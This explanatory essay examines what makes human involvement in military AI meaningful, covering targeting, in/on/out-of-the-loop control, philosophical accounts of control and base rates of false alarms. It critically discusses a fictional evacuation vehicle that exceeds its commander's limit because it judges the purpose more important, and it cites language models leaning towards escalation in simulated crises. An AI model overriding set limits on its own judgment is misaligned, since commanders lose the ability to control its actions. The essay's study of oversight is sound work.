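# Meaningful and Informed Human Involvement in Military AI

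## Where do people come into military uses of AI?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software, usually trained on large amounts of data, that armed forces use to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. They use it to sort intelligence, find targets, plan operations and guide weapons, as well as for routine work such as scheduling repairs. These uses raise ethical problems, especially where people may die, and the most common answer is that humans must stay involved. Human involvement means any part that people play in developing, authorising, directing, supervising or reviewing a military AI system. This includes the engineer who picks the training data and the lawyer who reads the report after a strike.

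What a person can usefully do depends on the system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should avoid the word "AI" in this debate as far as possible, because a criticism that is fair to one system often doesn't apply to another. For example, a face-recognition tool may confuse people who look alike, while software that summarises intercepted radio calls may flag a harmless local expression as suspect. For questions about human involvement, the useful division is between decision-support systems, autonomous weapons and AI agents.

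### Decision-support systems, autonomous weapons and AI agents

A decision-support system analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. Such systems date back to the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand; current versions learn patterns from data. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how one such system, the US military's Maven Smart System, passes the target information and the order to fire to the right artillery unit once a person has approved a strike.

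*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an imagined case in which people and software take turns. Analysts ask the system for the most important targets in an area. It combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by people living nearby, and returns a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of civilian damage for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft and weapons already on the scene. The new option involves a munition with a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer have to weigh the chance that the target escapes against the greater danger to civilians. People make every choice in this case, but they choose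 among options that the software has already sorted and ranked, and they could do so without anyone looking at the raw intercepts.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The American long-range anti-ship missile LRASM, for example, can pick out a particular target from a group of ships. People still set its limits beforehand and decide to launch it. The idea is not new and does not depend on AI, since some classifications count landmines as autonomous weapons, but the range of situations in which such weapons can work has changed. Wood and colleagues describe a "last mile" module from the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones, designed to complete an attack after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. A drone with this module may be under human control for most of its flight and autonomous only at the end.

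Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that the two kinds of system differ in whether a person chooses the specific target. With an autonomous weapon, people decide in advance what type of target it may attack, in what area and for how long, and sensors and software then determine which object it hits. With a decision-support system, a person decides whether to attack a particular building or individual. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, somebody has to believe the output and act on it before anyone is harmed.

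An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model (the technology behind chatbots), that pursues a goal through many steps it chooses itself. In April 2026, US Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for work on the Army's computer networks. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the team has mapped out an entire cyber protection unit made up of agents, some of them in the role of network analyst. The agents first practise in a sealed-off test environment and then work in the Army's own network, where human operators check their work and retrain them before the next task. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that no agent had yet strayed and that the command plans to loosen the restrictions step by step. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports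 on documents that show the military is also trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack adversaries.

These categories overlap in practice. In the decision-support system that Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine, agents gather the data. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has detected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires on its own. A crew can therefore turn something close to decision support into an autonomous weapon by changing a setting. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that policymakers may have to classify a system by how a force is using it at the time, which seems right, though it makes rules harder to write.

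### The targeting cycle

An attack usually follows a good deal of staff work. The targeting cycle is the military sequence of setting aims, finding and checking targets, choosing means, attacking and assessing the result. Armed forces use different versions, and the one in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has six phases. The phases are easier to follow with a made-up target, such as a radar that guides an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles.

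In the first phase, people set the aims. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, approves the broad sets of targets that forces may engage, and the commander of the operation states what the attacks should achieve, in what circumstances and within what limits. If the Council has not approved air defences as a target set, the radar does not get onto a target list. Blanchard and Bruun thought in mid-2025 that AI support for these higher aims was still more an aspiration than a reality, but the US military was already trying to change that with its Thunderforge project. Tangermann's *Pentagon Signs Deal to "Deploy AI Agents for Military Use"* describes the project as using agents for planning and operations. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it was to help two American regional commands develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and make strategic assessments.

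In the second phase, people find and check targets. Intelligence staff work out how the enemy's air defences fit together and which parts matter most. A validation board, chaired by the commander or a delegate and supported by legal staff, then asks whether attacking the radar would serve the commander's aims, whether it would be lawful, and whether the sources behind the file are accurate and credible. The radar may go onto the list of valid targets, or onto a restricted list if there are conditions on attacking it. Hospitals and other protected places belong on a no-strike list. Decision-support systems are already used in this phase. They can nominate a person as a target because data on that person's habits resembles data on other suspects, which is roughly how Israel's Lavender system reportedly works.

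In the third phase, specialists match weapons to the target and estimate collateral damage, the harm to civilians and their property that an attack would be likely to cause. They may find that jamming a radar would work as well as bombing it. In the fourth phase, the commander approves a prioritized list of targets, which is a formal order to the subordinate commands. If the staff cannot reduce the expected civilian harm, they may take the case to the commander, who approves or cancels the attack.

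The fifth phase is the attack itself and the detailed planning just before it. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify that the radar is still a military target. If it turns out to be something else, or if a crowd has gathered next to it and the likely harm has become excessive, those carrying out the attack should suspend it or call it off. Autonomous weapons operate only in this phase. If a weapon has no link to its operators after launch, nobody can abort the attack from then on, so whoever launches it has to foresee whether a crowd will gather.

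In the last stage, review, staff assess what the attack did to the radar and the wider air defences, track civilian casualties and advise whether to strike again. Their findings inform the next round. NATO also wants formal records of decisions and the advice behind them, particularly when staff validate targets and when the commander approves them. Without these records, reviewers will struggle to tell a reasonable mistake from a careless one.

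In real operations, these phases overlap and repeat, and the time for each varies enormously. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the standard American timetable for planned air strikes at 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the flying day, with about 24 of those hours for developing and nominating targets. A target that appears unexpectedly during the day's operations leaves far less time for checks. Armed forces want software to make up for that lack of time, and Tucker (2026) describes one such tool in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. Getting options in seconds gives people more time to examine them only if commanders use the time saved for checking rather than for striking sooner.

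### In, on and out of the loop

People who argue about military AI often describe the human role by its place in a loop of decisions that ends in an attack. Bode (2025) sets out the usual vocabulary in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. A person in the loop must approve each attack, either by considering a specific target or by choosing from a list. A person on the loop supervises a system that can detect and fire on targets by itself. The supervisor can intervene, though perhaps only within a short time. A person out of the loop (Bode writes "off the loop") can neither approve nor intervene.

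These phrases describe a person's position in the process, but not how much influence that person has. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Even if that is true without exception, an officer in the loop may have read the file, know where the software tends to go wrong, have twenty minutes to think and be free to refuse, or may have a set of coordinates, a confidence score and forty more targets waiting. Bode warns that the second sort of involvement can be "ornamental", since it gives the reassuring appearance of control with little effect on what happens. A supervisor on the loop with good information and a working abort button might well have more influence than someone in the loop who approves one target after another.

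The vocabulary also focuses attention on the end of the process. By the time a target reaches the person who approves it, other people have chosen the training data, decided what the software should count as suspicious and tested it. Bode and others therefore prefer to look for human influence across a system's whole life, from research to retirement. With AI agents, whether a person is in the loop also depends on which action is meant. In Eubank's account, operators check an agent's work between tasks, so they are in the loop for the next assignment, but they may be only on the loop, or out of it, for the many small steps the agent takes during a task. The dispute behind the phrase "meaningful human control" is about what would make a person's role more than nominal.

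### What people must judge, and how they can go wrong

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, sets out much of what a person must decide before approving an attack. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objects, though civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under NATO doctrine, a normally civilian object is presumed not to be helping the enemy's military effort if there is doubt, but the United States entered a reservation to that presumption. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that commanders expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common measure, so comparing them takes judgment even when the estimates are good. Precautions include checking the target, choosing the weapon and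 method that endanger civilians least, and stopping when the facts change. They are required where feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances with the information reasonably available.

A person who makes these judgments with a machine's help can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It may lead an officer to approve a strike on a wedding party because the screen shows a convoy. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output although it is good enough to rely on, and may lead an officer to ignore a correct warning that there are children in the building.

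Supporters of human involvement hope that it will answer several ethical problems:

- AI may lead to unlawful killing, for instance when software labels civilians as fighters or underestimates how many people an attack would hurt.
- Responsibility may get lost. A machine can cause a harm for which no person can fairly take the blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.
- Letting a machine select people for death may fail to respect them as human beings. Wood and colleagues worry in particular about tools that let people offload the morally weighty task of deciding who might live or die.
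- Errors may spread. A tired analyst gets one file wrong at a time, whereas a fault in widely used software can recur in list after list, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that staff under time pressure have difficulty verifying what it produces.
- Armed forces may use force too readily, because software makes strikes quicker to arrange or because it recommends them too often. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which advanced language models leaned markedly towards escalation when time was short.

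## What makes human involvement meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a dispute with the British government. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's doctrine, published two years earlier, was less clear. It described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. According to the doctrine, letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be lawful if the system weighed the legal principles properly. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, compared the two positions and pointed out that the minister's promise would not rule out even fully autonomous weapons if setting some limits on a mission counts as control, because somebody always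 sets those limits.

Article 36 therefore wanted control to be "meaningful", and gave three requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners know the target area, the aims of the mission, why a particular object has come up as a target, and what the weapon will do there both immediately and later.
- **Action.** A person starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

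The group applied these requirements to each individual attack. A single attack may target several objects, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need a new assessment of the target, the surroundings and the likely effects.

The idea caught on quickly. Also in 2013, Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war", as reported in IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. In November, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked diplomats at what point control stops being meaningful; the convention is the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. But as the idea spread, many people dropped the words "over individual attacks".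 *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that the phrase could now refer to control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), for example, tied it to selecting and engaging targets. A commander who can recall a whole fleet of drones controls the system but may know nothing about any one of its attacks.

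Two American analysts tried to settle the content by looking at weapons that armed forces already use. According to Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, control has three essential components:

- Operators make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons".
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
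- Design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon's use.

Horowitz and Scharre use the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. The pilot may have only seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and processors, and a computer guides the missile. They think this pilot plainly has meaningful control, so such control cannot require direct perception, long deliberation or guiding the weapon all the way to the target. In Just Security they added that if a definition excludes many weapons that forces have used for decades without controversy, it must fail to capture what is new about autonomy. This constraint is reasonable only for weapons whose use really was uncontroversial, and it assumes that older practices were good enough.

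Horowitz and Scharre also noticed that people wanted different things from the phrase. Some treated it as a design principle that helps forces obey the existing laws of war. Others wanted an additional requirement that would make a weapon illegal if people did not control it, even if it complied with every existing rule. Much of the later disagreement about definitions comes from this difference.

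### Responding to human reasons

An operator can be present, awake and causally necessary, and still have no real control. A common example is someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to explain what is missing by returning to the much older philosophical question of when people are responsible for their own actions.

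Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that responsibility requires "guidance control". The process that leads to an action must respond to reasons across a fairly broad range of circumstances, and it must be the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see an injured person in the street and know that they ought to help, but be unable to go out. The first condition fails here because the phobia has made the process unresponsive to a reason the person fully accepts. Brainwashing undermines the second condition, because the resulting process may respond to reasons but is not the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which a commander acts. If that is right, the whole arrangement of people and machines has to meet both conditions.

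The first condition, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and is spelled out with conditionals about what would happen if things were different. Suppose a commander uses a system to find out whether children are at a target.

1. If children were there, the system would indicate that they were.
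2. If no children were there, the system would not indicate that they were.

Both must hold over a suitable range of situations, not only the present one. The system must also respond to what people would want done about the facts, so that its behaviour would change if their relevant reasons changed.

A well-known failure in image recognition shows why the conditionals are needed. Software trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies did so very well by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A target-recognition system could pass its trials in the same way, by detecting an accidental feature of the places where enemy vehicles had been photographed.

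The second condition, "tracing", is that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands it well enough to take responsibility. A drunk driver may be incapable of good judgment at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because they decided to drink before driving. With complex machines, someone other than the operator may be responsible. Pilots normally follow their collision-avoidance system in an emergency, because there is no time to do anything else. A pilot who never checked whether the cockpit would allow a justified override may be to blame for a collision, but if the pilot did check and the designers had misunderstood their own system, the designers are responsible.

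This account is more exact than the lists of requirements. It allows a system to be under meaningful human control because it tracks the reasons of designers or lawmakers, even when it overrides its operator. A system under meaningful human control can also serve a wicked aim. The account's main weakness is that two people can agree about everything a weapon does and still disagree about whether it tracks the relevant reasons, because they disagree about which reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and they also accept that somebody has to set a threshold for how reliable the tracking must be.

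### What the person is for

Another approach starts with the jobs people are supposed to do. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* derives a human role from each of the main moral objections to autonomous weapons.

Amoroso and Tamburrini call human control meaningful only when people fill three roles. The first is the "fail-safe actor", who catches mistakes that engineered safeguards miss. Machines and people tend to make different mistakes; testers have, for example, tricked image-recognition software into identifying a turtle as a rifle. A person may therefore prevent a disaster even if the machine makes fewer mistakes overall. The second is the "accountability attractor", who has enough knowledge and intention for a court to assign criminal responsibility if the attack breaks the law. The third is the "moral agency enactor",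 who ensures that a decision about someone's life comes from a being capable of moral choice.

Requiring all three together matters because an armed force could easily provide the second without the first, by putting an officer's name on every strike and giving that officer no way to notice a mistake. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

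How closely people must be involved varies, on this view, with the mission, the place and the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can override it.
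5. A program selects and attacks within goals that people set beforehand, and nobody is involved after that.

Under the proposal, weapons would by default need one of the two most demanding arrangements, but states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. For example, a supervisor with a veto might be enough for a system that only shoots down incoming shells. The fifth arrangement doesn't count as meaningful involvement unless the area and time are so narrow that people can reliably trace the targeting decision to a human. The proposal is deliberately cautious because its authors doubt that commanders can predict how complicated weapons will behave in complicated places.

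In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2025) observes that most policy proposals rely on meaningful control or appropriate judgment to reduce risk, although people can exercise either in various ways. Davidovic proposes a taxonomy of purposes, types and targets. According to a summary by PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where Davidovic works, policymakers must be explicit about why they want humans involved, what kind of involvement they want, and what exactly the policy governs.

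Human involvement can serve more varied purposes than the usual debate implies. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) lists nine, taken from the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price. People may be there to correct errors, step in when the machine breaks down, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or take the blame. They may also represent other people's values, slow things down, keep a human in a job, or connect the system to its users.

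A rule that an officer must approve every target could serve several purposes. If the purpose is to correct errors, the officer needs time and some source of information other than the software's own output. If it is accountability, it matters more that the officer has authority and that the decision is well recorded. If it is to slow the process down, even a rather inattentive officer may help. The rule also has to specify whether it governs the software that nominates targets, the act of approval or the whole procedure. If a ministry writes "meaningful human control" into its policy without settling both the purpose and what the rule governs, it leaves those choices to whoever designs the approval screen. It is hard to see how anyone could decide how much control is enough without first answering Davidovic's questions, although the questions themselves don't set a threshold.

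### Appropriate judgment and timely choices

The United States has instead preferred to speak of human judgment. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person exercises judgment by deciding whether to attack, with which weapon, and under what conditions. This doesn't require control of the weapon after it is fired; a mortar crew can exercise judgment even though it cannot call the shell back. The word "appropriate" makes the amount of judgment depend on the circumstances, so a system defending a ship against missiles may need less of it at the moment of firing than a weapon searching for vehicles in a town.

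One complaint is that "appropriate" can mean whatever the user likes. Horowitz and Scharre made much the same complaint about "meaningful human control", writing that at best the phrase "merely shifts the debate to, 'what is meaningful?'" Supporters of "control" consider it more precise and "judgment" more passive, since a person can judge well and still be unable to affect anything. Supporters of "judgment" reply that "control" suggests operating the weapon by hand.

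DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the American government has misread the advocates of meaningful human control. An American paper for the 2018 UN talks repeatedly described control as "manual control", which is narrower than what most advocates intend. DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon already applies something like meaningful human control through scattered requirements. Its directive requires realistic testing, interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and training on what a system can and cannot do. These requirements are close to Horowitz and Scharre's three components. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a person must be able to intervene after the weapon is launched.

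Scientists who design military systems tend to see control as a matter of degree, which gets around some of this. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, work from an earlier definition by Boardman and Butcher. Control, on that definition, is the ability to make "timely, informed choices" that influence AI-based systems and enable the best possible operational outcomes. Boardman and Butcher had two motives in mind: meaningful control, which serves law and ethics, and effective control, which serves military performance. A NATO team broke the idea down into six dimensions, each of which can be present to a greater or lesser extent:

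- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- ability to change the system's behaviour, either in real time or by setting bounds in advance
- time to take in information, decide and act
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system, including where its information comes from and how good it is
- ability to predict what the system will do in different circumstances.

What people must understand, and how they could come to understand it, is a large subject of its own. The list is useful because control can fail on one dimension while seeming adequate on the others. For example, an analyst who has perfect information but only four seconds to decide has almost no control.

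The original definition ties control to the best operational outcome, which wrongly implies that people only use control to win more efficiently. A commander who calls off a promising attack is also exercising control. A later NATO working description, which Boardman and McNeish also quote, is better because it covers both enabling a desired effect and preventing an undesired one. Boardman and McNeish also discuss "nominal human control", a term from the UN talks that means much the same as Bode's "ornamental" involvement.

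### Control before launch

In making a case against the loop metaphor, DiNapoli argues partly that a person can control a weapon by deciding everything beforehand. Like Bode, DiNapoli objects that the metaphor sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement and draws attention away from designers and testers. DiNapoli adds that nobody can say where a loop begins and ends, and that the metaphor defines people's position in relation to the machine, when the machine should be subordinate to them.

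Adaptive cruise control shows how hard it is to draw the boundary between being in the loop and on the loop. The same driver, doing the same things, is in the loop if the relevant process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car in front. The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors, shows why the design stage matters. The Navy at first blamed the crew, who had lost track of which station was steering the ship, but federal accident investigators found that the design of a fairly new touch-screen system had made such errors more likely.

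DiNapoli proposes a simple test in place of the loop: human control is generally meaningful if a person can still understand the system and shape its outcomes. People can do this as designers and testers, operators, or supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. DiNapoli compares this to a father walking in the park with his own child and a neighbour's. He can rely on calling out to his own child, whom he has spent years teaching, but may need to take the neighbour's child by the hand.

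The strongest version of this view is that a weapon that stays within limits its users chose is only carrying out their will. DiNapoli quotes the lawyer Brian Cox on C-RAM, a gun system that detects and shoots down incoming shells, sometimes with no human decision at the moment of firing. Cox argues that because programmers have studied the data and decided what counts as a threat, "it is humans, not algorithms, who truly make the targeting decision". Boardman and McNeish add that control in advance may be the only control available if jamming cuts communications, an attack comes too fast, or one person has too many machines to watch. But they say somebody must have thought through the moral and legal contingencies first.

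From the beginning, Article 36 rejected the view that setting a mission's parameters was sufficient. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that a human operator must make a decision close in time to each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that a commander who releases a weapon relies on a mental picture of the battlefield, and is in control only as long as the real battlefield resembles it. They cite the British Brimstone missile. An early version searched for targets by itself inside a "kill box" drawn by the operator. That version was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

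The Brimstone episode shows that the box was not good enough for Afghanistan, where fighters and civilians were often close together, but not that a box is never good enough. Cox's argument has a similar limit. It works for C-RAM because nearly everything that follows a mortar shell's trajectory is a mortar shell, and because a shell is a threat wherever in the base it is heading. Programmers can settle that in advance, but not whether destroying a particular truck would be excessive, since that depends on who is standing next to it. Limits set beforehand therefore reflect the user's intentions only in situations the user anticipated.

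Some researchers prefer to speak of "command" rather than "control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that control implies direct oversight and the capacity to intervene, which makes little sense for machines that militaries buy for their autonomy. Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and desired result and leaves the method to subordinates. Devitt, who introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023, had proposed a stricter approach, in which advance control directives define what a machine may do across a range of scenarios, similar to the instructions patients write for their future care.

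Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional story in which an uncrewed vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander picks one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report any deviation that would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, finds that it is in a communications dead zone, and proceeds because delay would endanger the soldier. The commander approves the detour while it is already under way.

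For a casualty evacuation this seems fine, and a good human driver would have done the same. But the vehicle exceeded a limit because it calculated that the purpose mattered more. A weapon with the same latitude might leave its permitted area to follow an escaping target. Human subordinates who exceed their orders can explain themselves and face a court martial, and their commanders know them. Hepworth and colleagues would hold the unit as a whole accountable. They concede that mutual trust, one of the main principles of mission command, does not carry over to machines, and that a commander can only have confidence in them. "Command" is probably a fair description of how people will direct capable systems. But commanding weapons requires some limits that the machine may never exceed for the sake of the purpose, and command within such limits looks much like control exercised in advance.

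### A loitering munition over a bounded area

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy a mobile radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles. It has a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until its sensor finds a target and then dives into it. The crew marks out a ten-by-ten-kilometre area, sets the munition to attack only signals that match this type of radar, and releases it for two hours. Soon after launch, jamming cuts the crew's link to it. Drone footage from an hour earlier showed nobody near the suspected site, but there is a village in one corner of the area. After ninety minutes, the enemy drives the radar into the village, parks it by the school and switches it on, and the munition attacks.

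The crew met some of Article 36's requirements. They launched the weapon by a positive act, they can answer for it, and they had only one attack to control because the munition can strike only once. But they did not have the information Article 36 requires. Nobody knew why this object, in this place, had become the target, and choosing the area and the signal does not make up for that. The two hours between launch and strike matter a lot, because if the munition had struck within a minute or so, the crew's knowledge of the area would still have been more or less current.

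Horowitz and Scharre would also find fault, for a different reason. Their standard is that the crew must know enough at release to ensure that the attack will be lawful. They don't require anyone to watch the munition or be able to stop it. This crew chose a loitering weapon because the radar moves, and they put a village within the weapon's reach. The same release over an empty desert could easily meet the standard if the weapon were well tested and the crew trained.

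On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, tracking requires that the munition would have held off because of the school. Its sensor detects only radar signals, so tracking fails, even if a well-informed commander signed the order and tracing succeeds. A munition with a good camera that reliably avoided attacking near people might satisfy tracking, even with the link still dead. Their account differs most from Article 36's here, because it allows an improvement in the machine to increase human control without any person making another decision.

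Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a case close to this one. The Harpy NG, an Israeli munition, can search an area for enemy radars for up to nine hours, and they worry that an enemy may move a radar next to a school or hospital. They would not have allowed the release. They would still object if the link were restored and the crew had an abort button, since they might accept mere supervision only for defensive systems that fire at objects. Even in a desert with no civilians, they would want a person to approve the target before the munition attacked a radar with people in it.

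DiNapoli's test leads to the unexpected result that the crew arguably had meaningful control. They could understand the munition and shape what it did, and they could have drawn the area to leave out the village. They are arguably to blame because they had this control and used it badly. If the manufacturer had falsely told them that the munition could recognise civilians, they would only have seemed to have control, and the responsibility would lie further up the chain.

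Boardman and Butcher's definition describes several aspects of the crew's control but gives no single verdict. Before launch, the crew had freedom, time and the power to set limits. After the link failed they had none of these, and their understanding of the situation got worse with every minute. The American standard also depends on the details, and its wording does not specify how much further judgment is appropriate. Little might be appropriate over a desert, and much more with a village nearby. A commander who had worked out how far a truck can drive in two hours would have been exercising the sort of judgment the standard refers to. Under Hepworth and colleagues' proposal, a munition that only matches signals is unfit for the role of subordinate because it cannot interpret a commander's intent to spare civilians.

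Davidovic's questions help explain why these answers diverge. If people are there to catch mistakes, the crew needed a working link and a picture of the target. If they are there to take responsibility, a well-informed decision at launch may be enough. If they are there so that a human decides who dies, it matters whether choosing a type of radar counts as deciding about the people inside the truck. Policymakers also have to decide whether a policy governs the munition's design, the order to release it or the brigade's procedures, since the crew could follow good rules for one of these while the rules for the others were inadequate.

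### The common minimum

These accounts differ, but a person's mere presence is not enough under any of them, and they share some conditions for meaningful involvement. At least one identifiable person must understand what the system is likely to do where it will operate. That person must have the time, authority and practical means to make a choice that changes the result, including the choice to hold back. Others must be able to hold that person responsible based on what he or she actually knew and could do.

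This is a minimal requirement, and it leaves open whether the choice may come before launch and how many attacks one choice may cover. It still excludes many cases, such as an officer who approves strikes too quickly to check them. A commander would probably meet it by releasing a munition to operate over an empty desert for ten minutes, knowing what its sensor can and cannot detect.

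## What must people know about a system to make an informed decision?

Suppose that software at a brigade headquarters marks a truck on a nearby road as military. The duty officer has ten minutes to decide whether to recommend a strike, and she is free to refuse. If she has clear video of the truck, she can check for herself and needs to know very little about the software. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a similar case, in which a recognition system flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons its users could not have predicted. Someone reviews the footage and sees that there is no weapon, so no one acts on the mistake.

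But suppose the truck is under trees at night, and the software has marked it because of radar returns and a pattern of earlier journeys. The officer can't check the mark by eye, so it is most of her evidence. It is good evidence only if the software would rarely mark a civilian truck. If she doesn't know how rarely, she can't tell whether the mark is strong evidence or almost none. More time won't help, and although she has the authority to refuse, refusing would be as much of a guess as approving.

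A decision is informed when the person making it knows enough about the target, the setting, and the system's capabilities and limits to judge the system's output. Most of this knowledge concerns how the system performed in tests and how closely the conditions of use resemble the test conditions, and very little of it is computer science.

### Error rates and base rates

Test results apply to a particular task under particular conditions. Software that reliably tells tanks from buses may do badly at telling an army supply truck from a local bakery's truck of the same model. The officer therefore has to know which vehicles, terrain, weather and sensors the tests covered.

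She also needs two error rates, one for how often the software misses a military vehicle and one for how often it raises a false alarm over a civilian one. A single accuracy figure combines them, although a miss may leave soldiers exposed to attack and a false alarm may get a family killed. Even both rates don't tell her how far to believe an alarm. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) explains why, in a review written for managers of American bomb detectors, cargo screeners and similar equipment. Developers ask what share of real threats set off an alarm and what share of harmless items did, but an operator who has just heard an alarm wants to know what share of alarms are real. That share depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common real threats are among everything the system examines.

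Take a classifier that is right 95% of the time on military vehicles and 95% of the time on civilian ones. On an ordinary road, 2% of the vehicles are military. On a supply route near the front, the figure is 20%. For every 1,000 vehicles, the results are as follows:

| | Ordinary road (2% military) | Supply route (20% military) |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 20 | 200 |
| Civilian vehicles | 980 | 800 |
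| Correct alarms (95% of military vehicles) | 19 | 190 |
| False alarms (5% of civilian vehicles) | 49 | 40 |
| All alarms | 68 | 230 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 19 ÷ 68 = 28% | 190 ÷ 230 = 83% |

In general, if *d* is the share of military vehicles that the software detects, *f* is the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags, and *p* is the share of all vehicles that are military, then

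share of alarms that are correct = (*d* × *p*) ÷ (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

The reason is easier to see with odds. An alarm is 19 times as likely for a military vehicle as for a civilian one (95% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 19. On the ordinary road, those odds rise from 1 to 49 to 19 to 49, so the vehicle is still more likely to be civilian. On the supply route, they start at 1 to 4 and rise to 19 to 4.

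The software is the same in both columns, and its developers could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate in either place. A program that labelled every vehicle civilian would be 98% accurate on the ordinary road. To make 95% of the alarms correct there, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives a medical example of the same effect, which people find unintuitive. If a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill.

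The officer has to estimate the base rate from intelligence and past traffic on the road, because it won't be in the software's manual. It can also change within hours, for instance if a brigade moves at night or civilians flee. The Patriot air-defence crews who went to Iraq in 2003 had prepared for heavy missile attacks. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter in the first thirty days, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If each of those flights had passed one battery, and the system had mistaken only one in a thousand for a missile, the crews would have faced 41 false alarms alongside nine real attacks. On 22 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as a missile, killing both people on board. The crews were working with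 an outdated idea of what was in the sky, though other things had also failed, including the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft.

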